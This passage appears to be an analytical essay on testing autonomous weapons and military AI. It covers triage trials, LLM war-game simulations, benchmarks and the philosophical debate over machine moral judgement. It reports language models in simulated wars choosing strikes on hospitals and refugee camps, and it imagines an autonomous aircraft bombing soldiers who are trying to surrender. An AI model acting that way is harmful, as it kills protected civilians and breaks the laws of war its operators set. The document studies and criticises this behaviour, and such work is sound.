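British and American scientists repeated the exercise at two British bases in October 2025, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. Dstl had published no figures when it described the trial in March 2026. Participants judged the decisions of a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. This kept prejudice against machines from affecting their judgments, but it does not show whether they would still delegate if they knew it was an AI.

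The programme accounts for moral disagreement better than a test with one answer key, and it makes values visible enough for people to argue about. But a decision can closely match a medic's and still be wrong. A medic who treats a bystander before a more badly injured thief breaks the usual triage rule of ignoring blame, and software that copies the medic will break it too. High affiliation focus could also lead the software to violate the First Geneva Convention. An army would need to fix those limits in advance and let the profile decide only what remains, such as whether to keep searching. It would also have to choose which medic's values the software copies.

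These limits matter more as supervision decreases. The second phase, which began in April 2025, is about delegating decisions to AI without a human supervising each one, and extends the work to cyber defence.

### Language models in simulated wars

Armies also want language models to help plan operations. The best-known early tests, such as simulations by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, measured whether models escalated a crisis. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted their code to test which targets models would choose.

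Each simulation had six invented countries, all run by the same model, in an air war that lasted 14 turns. On each turn a country could pick three actions from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, strikes on military targets, strikes on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and strikes on five kinds of civilian target, among them hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each model, ten in each of three regions.

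| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Average civilian-target strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

With six countries each taking up to three actions a turn for 14 turns, a simulation can include up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of them. That is still far too many, as the list of actions gave no military reason for bombing a refugee camp. Testers should count simulations as well as single decisions, because a model that rarely chooses a civilian target may still commit a war crime in most simulations.

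The models' choices grew more harmful as the fighting went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the civilian deaths expected from each dual-use or civilian strike, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Each estimate is rough because it is based on only three past attacks, so the estimates are better for comparing models than for predicting harm. The rise matters more than the exact figures because a test made up of single questions would miss it.

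Strikes on civilian targets depended on the choice of model but little on the region. An army that switched suppliers could therefore change how its software treats civilians without changing its own rules. All three models are now old, so the figures are poor evidence about newer ones.

Larger question sets have followed. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests 21 commercial models with 519 prompts on the law of war, rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, and reports critical gaps. It scores refusals as well as accuracy, which is sensible because a model that refused every military question would be safe but useless. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests nine models on 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, and finds that missing information and compressing a model to fit a small computer both affect reliability. A drone that had to work without a radio link would need a compressed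 model, so a good result from the full model in a data centre may not apply to the drone.

### Whether stated rules change behaviour

These studies are weak evidence on whether a model fights differently when given rules of engagement. Drinkall varied the model and the region, but not the rules. The question sets test whether a model's answers match the law, but a model can answer correctly about a rule and still break it under pressure.

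The triage work gives better evidence that instructions matter, since stating a value changed which patient the model chose. In Diller and colleagues' simulations, reordering the target priorities also changed the drone's route. Instructions can therefore change behaviour in a test, but it is much less certain that a ban on striking hospitals would hold until the fourteenth turn of a war that the model's side was losing.

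Testers could run each scene twice, with one rule changed, to check that the robot changes only the behavior that rule covers. At a checkpoint, one version might allow fire on a car that rams the barrier, while the other forbids it unless a person is in danger. The robot should act differently only when a car rams the barrier and nobody is in danger. If it also began holding ambulances longer, the new rule would have had an unintended effect. The ASIMOV solicitation already lists changes in the rules of engagement as a way to make scenarios harder, so its scenario generators could be suited to this test.

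### How much a high score would prove

A low score is more informative than a high one. If a drone marks targets beside civilians in a simple simulation, an army has enough reason to keep it away from towns. If it never does, the army has learned only that one version of the software did well on the scenes and measure the testers chose.

Simulated flights also cannot test some of the five principles, because they are duties for developers. Someone has to check those by looking at the developers' work. Someone also has to check what happens afterwards. Government auditors found that officials may not know whether anyone will monitor the system at that stage.

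The gap between simulation and the field is partly deliberate. DARPA accepts that artificial images can't fully reproduce real sensor data, and says it wants to measure a weapon's reasoning separately from its detection. Diller and colleagues can give the drone a perfect description of the scene to find out whether an error comes from its perception or its rules, while Akay and colleagues assume that their simulated weapon recognises targets reliably. Separating the two helps to find faults, but in the field the errors combine. If a robot perceives 80 per cent of scenes correctly, and makes the right choice in 99 per cent of those, it gets both right in only about 79 per cent of all scenes. Diller and colleagues add that simulation can't test whether the off switch works or the hardware can withstand tampering.

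Developers may also tune a system to the test. New scenarios make it harder to memorise answers, but a developer with access to the generator can train on thousands of its scenes. Saab considers this an advantage because gradually harder scenarios help autonomous systems learn ethically aligned actions, and they may well do so. But if the simulator's civilians always walk upright and carry nothing, a drone could learn to spare figures of that shape and score excellently, then fail to recognise a woman bent under a bundle of firewood as a civilian.

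The usual protection is to keep the final test scenes from developers and to repeat the test after each change to the software. DARPA's government team could do this. But outsiders can't challenge a test they can't see, and DARPA's position on openness is unclear. In the solicitation, DARPA expected contractors to need permission before publishing results, but in its December 2024 announcement it promised public work and tools open to the world. It would make sense to publish the scoring rules and keep only the final scenes secret. People outside the military could then object to how the test is scored, and developers would still face scenes they had not practised on.

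## The case against delegating moral decisions to machines

Some critics would object to a military robot with moral rules even if it passed every test. The ICRC distinguishes these critics from people who only doubt that the technology works. Better sensors would resolve doubts about whether a drone can recognise a tank, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks no machine should decide to kill, however accurate it is.

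Critics object to delegating moral decisions to machines on four main grounds: moral judgement, respect for the dead, blame, and how talk of ethical robots affects the public. How much each objection matters depends on whether the machine is an unarmed rescue robot, a weapon aimed at objects or a weapon aimed at people.

### Rules without judgement

When the Navy announced the 2014 grant, Noel Sharkey told Tucker that he did not expect the project to produce a moral robot. In his view, a moral agent must understand other people and know what it means to suffer, whereas a robot with rules would follow "a human designer's idea of ethics". Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, similarly argues that autonomous weapons cannot be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them.

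Some defenders of autonomous weapons agree that the machines aren't moral agents. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) accepts that the drone swarms and robot submarines of the near future will get their goals from people, and argues that they can therefore malfunction or make mistakes but can't commit war crimes. The dispute is over whether a machine that isn't a moral agent can still do what a good moral agent would do.

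Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that such a machine would always lack something essential. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a post by the philosopher John Danaher, sets out their argument in three steps:

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. People can't reduce it to such a list.
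3. Therefore a weapon can't exercise moral judgement.

For the second step they rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. The rehabilitation robot that would show another exercise to a patient with a hurt knee is a small example. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that people don't use general principles in moral judgement at all.

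Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, makes a related criticism of Arkin's ethical governor. He thinks Arkin treats ethics as clear rules with a clear order of priority, when it depends on what actions mean. The same shot may be murder, self-defence or a lawful act of war, and telling which requires understanding ideas such as intention, rights and justice.

Many of these designs require the robot to ask a human when it is unsure. Sparrow also doubts that a robot can do this safely, because recognising that a moral question is difficult takes as much judgement as answering it. An army that can't trust the robot's answers therefore can't trust it to notice which ones are doubtful. This slightly overstates the problem, because engineers can choose a trigger that needs no moral judgement, such as any person within 150 metres of the target, although such a trigger catches only the difficult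 cases that somebody foresaw.

The first of the three steps is the easiest to attack. Danaher points out that a machine can learn from sample cases without anyone writing down the principles. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* cites AlphaGo, a program that learned patterns in the board game Go on its own and beat the best human players. For weapons, the article suggests training a neural network on battlefield recordings and simulations in which people have scored each possible action as more or less moral. This would remove the need for a complete list of principles, but the scorers would still disagree, and nobody could read the resulting rules, which was Arkin's objection to learning.

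A simpler answer is that lawful behaviour may be enough. Purves and his colleagues accept that a machine might make fewer mistakes than a soldier, both about the facts and in carrying out a decision. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who still picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. In 100 attacks, the soldier would hit 15 more wrong targets than the machine. It would be hard to explain to those victims' families why the soldier was the better choice.

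Purves and his colleagues reply that people who fight must also act for the right reasons, which a machine can't do. They compare the machine to a sociopath who shoots only lawful targets but feels nothing about it, and whom most people would not want in their army. But part of the unease about the sociopath is that he may stop following the rules when nobody is watching, and that worry doesn't apply to a machine with fixed rules. Purves and his colleagues also accept that a large enough improvement in conduct could outweigh their objection.

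The objection is most serious for weapons aimed at people, because surrender, wounds and intentions take so many forms that no list will cover them. It matters much less for a weapon that hunts submarines in the open ocean. Sparrow himself accepts that machines can reliably tell military objects from civilian ones in anti-submarine warfare, air combat and fire against enemy artillery. He says the claim that they never could "simply looks false". A rescue robot will also meet cases that no rule covers, but it doesn't have to be a moral agent to reach a trapped man, and a fire officer can correct many of its mistakes before they kill anyone.

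### Respect for the person killed

Sparrow's own case against autonomous weapons starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that people must treat one another as persons even in war, so whatever a soldier does to an enemy must be aimed at him "as a subject". A soldier who fires at a man because he is a fighter, and would have held fire if he were a civilian, has at least considered who the man is. If a machine selects the man, perhaps no human being has considered him.

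Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on unlawful killings, made the same objection in terms of dignity. The ICRC quotes his warning that people would become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". It also cites a 2012 article by Peter Asaro on how automation dehumanises decisions to kill, listing it among the objections that apply however good the technology is. These critics care about how a person dies and who decided it, as well as whether the law allowed it.

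The ICRC points out that a soldier can decide to spare a lawful target, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its description of a target. Arkin's governor, for instance, has no rule for sparing someone out of pity. Heather Roff, then a scholar at the University of Denver, similarly warned in a debate at the Naval Postgraduate School that taking emotion out of combat also removes empathy and mercy.

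Defenders reply that armies already kill people they know nothing about. A gun crew firing over a hill doesn't see who is on the other side, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow adds the example of an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. If that officer can respect the people he kills, so can one who launches an autonomous weapon, because in both cases the officer does the killing and the weapon is his tool. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter to a combatant whether a machine or a human kills him.

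An autonomous weapon is more like a mine than a cruise missile, which weakens the comparison that defenders draw with the missile. Somebody chose the missile's target, but the user of an autonomous weapon gives it only a description of a target, an area and a period of time. States agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC describes laying a mine as a primitive way of delegating the decision to kill, and says the lack of control over how long mines stayed active contributed to the ban.

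Sparrow's second argument applies even if the weapon is only a tool. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on what people in a society regard as disrespectful. Sparrow thinks most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, and that this shared feeling likewise makes it disrespectful. He concludes that this feeling is strong enough to justify a treaty, although he admits that an argument from convention is weaker than critics might like.

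The argument is weaker still if people don't share the unease. The Ipsos poll showed that opposition varies widely between countries, and attitudes may change as the weapons become familiar. But the ICRC describes a separate 2017 survey in which the American public and Dutch defence ministry staff were similarly concerned about the loss of human dignity, so the unease is not limited to people who know little about armies. States whose people share it have a good reason to agree on a ban, but the argument gives them little with which to persuade a state whose people feel differently.

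The ICRC considers the loss of dignity most troubling in weapons that target people directly. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles hardly raises the problem, but one that targets tanks does, because tanks have crews. Weapons aimed at objects can also kill bystanders, as in Zaporizhzhia. Rescue robots do not kill anyone on purpose, but a person whom a robot leaves under the rubble to help someone else might reasonably want a human to have made that choice.

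### Who answers for the machine

In a 2007 paper that The Gradient quotes, Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. But the commander didn't order the attack, the programmers may not have foreseen it, and it is hard to see how a court could punish an aircraft.

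The Gradient presents an argument against using autonomous robots in war. It is unjust to leave the people responsible for grave wrongs in war unpunished, but if a robot commits the wrong, nobody deserves the punishment. Using such robots in war is therefore unjust.

The usual reply is that the commander is responsible. The ICRC notes that armies presumably handle existing weapons this way, and that programmers or manufacturers could answer for malfunctions. A record of who authorised the mission, such as the one Arkin's responsibility advisor creates, would at least identify the responsible person in advance. Danaher has suggested going further and making commanders strictly liable for any improper harm their robots do, even if the commanders were not at fault. Strict liability would provide someone to punish and might make officers more careful about using robots.

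But strict liability doesn't answer Sparrow's complaint that the punishment would be unfair. A record of what the officer knew is more useful. Suppose test results show that the aircraft fails to recognize one surrender in eight, and the officer still sends it to a front where enemy soldiers are giving up. He has knowingly risked their lives and can fairly be held responsible for it. If the aircraft does something that no test suggested, his signature doesn't show that he knew of the risk. The ICRC raises the same doubt about criminal trials when the accused lacked the necessary knowledge or intent.

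Another objection is that moral responsibility requires more than naming a responsible person. Someone should be able to justify attacking these people in these circumstances, and "they matched the target profile" only explains what caused the attack. An officer can better justify using a weapon that flies for ten minutes than one that searches for two days, because less can change before it attacks. Short time limits may therefore do more for responsibility than requiring another signature.

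By 2016 Sparrow called his argument about responsibility controversial. He suspected that it applies only to machines with a rich kind of autonomy, and accepted that some planned weapons would have no agency and would only carry out their commanders' intentions. A weapon with Arkin's fixed rules is probably one of these, while a robot that learned its norms in the field would be closer to the aircraft in Sparrow's example. He also points out that the more supporters of these weapons praise a machine's complex decisions, the harder it becomes for them to call it a mere tool.

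There may also be too many people to blame, which Schieman finds far scarier than nobody being accountable. Lucas, quoted on the Blog of the APA, holds that responsibility belongs to "the system as a whole", including its human parts. That is reasonable as a description, but the rule-writer, engineer, tester and officer could then each blame the others.

Keeping a human in the team would help only partly. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) discusses "centaur warfighting", which combines human awareness of the situation with machine precision. But the ICRC warns that people place too much confidence in automated systems and may treat a machine as an authority that relieves them of responsibility.

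A 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues, described in The Gradient, suggests that people readily blame robots. Participants had to find seven objects in a game, and a robot called Robovie wrongly insisted that they had found only five. Researchers were secretly controlling the robot, but 71 per cent of participants thought it was acting on its own, and 65 per cent held it at least partly accountable. If people blame a robot for a wrong score, some soldiers will probably blame one for a death, which would shift blame away from the officer who sent it.

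The Gradient's own solution is that future robots could deserve blame themselves. They would have "machine guilt", a signal that makes them revise their behaviour when people criticise them. This could help correct errors, but since the robots would feel no pain, the families of the dead might not regard it as punishment.

Blame is hardest to assign when a weapon chooses which people to attack. If it attacks only a type of object in a set area, the person who chose the type and the area can usually answer for the result, unless civilians were there and nobody could have expected them. A rescue robot can also kill, for example by moving a beam onto someone. The Gradient counts medicine only as a possible case in which leaving a wrong unpunished would be unjust. After most rescue accidents, an investigation and compensation would probably matter more than punishment.

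### Making weapons easier to accept

Sharkey did not object to a robot that schedules help for wounded soldiers, which he called a good example, but he worried that the military would extend the same system to lethal weapons. In 2014 Tucker pointed out that the research was politically attractive because proof of robots doing "moral math" might reduce public anger and mistrust over armed drones. A government could then describe a weapon as ethical without showing its rules to anyone outside the military.

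Whoever controls the software can also change those rules. Engineers can replace a robot's rules without rebuilding it, which is convenient in a rehabilitation centre. In a war, a drone that spares funerals on Monday could attack one on Tuesday after an update, and the mourners would have no way of knowing that the rules had changed. Requiring two people's permission, as Arkin's prototype did, helps little if both work for the same general. Once someone has deleted the rule against shooting prisoners, a robot can't refuse an order to shoot them, as a soldier could.

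Policy may not provide a firm limit on delegating moral decisions to machines. Roff called it "disconcerting" that the Pentagon could change its directive on autonomous weapons without congressional approval.

Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, reply that governments will build autonomous weapons whatever philosophers think. They would ban only those that lack agreed moral programming or can't identify targets at least as well as humans, and they want states to develop the rest openly. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* similarly claims that the major powers were obviously never going to accept a ban.

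Events since then support part of this reply. Nothing public shows that the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia or the Ukrainian swarm near Bakhmut had any check for civilians, so even a crude governor might have been an improvement. But a ban could still be worthwhile, since many states gave up anti-personnel mines even though some powerful armies kept theirs.

Umbrello and colleagues also weaken their own case when they suggest that autonomous weapons could prevent wars through fear. They imagine a state threatening to use a swarm to "poison your streams, set fire to your farms". A weapon that obeyed the laws of war could not carry out that threat, so it would frighten an enemy only if its owner could turn off its ethical rules.

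This objection applies even to unarmed robots because it concerns the research and how governments use it. The 2014 team's main examples were rescue and medicine, but software that weighs conflicting norms could also go into an armed machine. In a weapon aimed at vehicles, an update might add people to the target profile. The danger is greatest in weapons already aimed at people, where a small change to a threshold or a list of protected places could kill people immediately. An unarmed rescue robot is safer in this respect because software alone can't arm it.

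### Could ethical weapons be preferable to soldiers?

Umbrello and colleagues also make the bolder claim that if engineers can build machines that reliably distinguish combatants from civilians, and can program them with moral values, then only those machines should fight. They use "ethical" to mean following the law of war and the rules of engagement. They leave out wider moral theories because philosophers don't agree on one. In a survey they cite, about 25 per cent of philosophers favoured theories based on duties, 23 per cent favoured theories based on consequences, and 18 per cent favoured theories based on character.

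Umbrello and colleagues conclude that only machines can act ethically. Much of their argument is Arkin's point that machines don't get tired, frightened or vengeful. The rest comes from Joseph Nadeau, who thinks that only an agent acting on reasons is free and can be held responsible. In his view, humans rarely act on reasons and often invent them afterwards, whereas a machine built on a theorem prover or a neural network always has reasons for what it does.

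This argument is too broad, because a theorem prover ordered to shell a hospital would also have reasons in this sense. And if humans hardly ever reason, there is little cause to trust the rules they write for machines. The argument is also unnecessary, because a weapon can comply with the law without free will.

Another argument is that armies should not expose their soldiers to unnecessary risk. Strawser, cited by the Blog of the APA, used this principle in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones in a just war as the latest of many weapons that move soldiers further from danger. The ICRC replies that remote control already does this, so the principle supports autonomy only where humans react too slowly, as in missile defence. That reply is less convincing when an enemy can jam the link and the alternative to an autonomous weapon is sending soldiers.

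The comparison of civilian deaths is more important, and Sparrow thinks Arkin sets the wrong standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. This is clearly right for deliberate killing. But armies also send soldiers who will make honest mistakes, and if a machine made fewer in the same conditions, that would be a good reason to prefer it. Sparrow's criticism is strongest when an army sends a machine that it expects to break the rules on distinction or proportionality.

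Some defenders say that the civilians would choose the machines. According to Brian Williams, whom Sparrow cites, people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were more destructive. Sparrow answers that choosing the less dangerous of two threats is not real consent. He is right, but the Pakistanis' preference is still evidence about which threat is worse.

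Defenders also have to assume that better weapons won't lead to more fighting. Sparrow argues that governments will go to war more readily if none of their own troops are killed, and Umbrello and colleagues acknowledge that cheap, expendable weapons could lower the threshold for war. Suppose machines kill two civilians for every ten combatants, where soldiers would have killed three. If governments then fight 50 percent more, killing 15 combatants instead of ten, the machines also kill three civilians and the benefit disappears. With any larger increase, more civilians die than soldiers would have killed. No test of a single weapon can measure this effect, because it depends on how often governments decide to use force.
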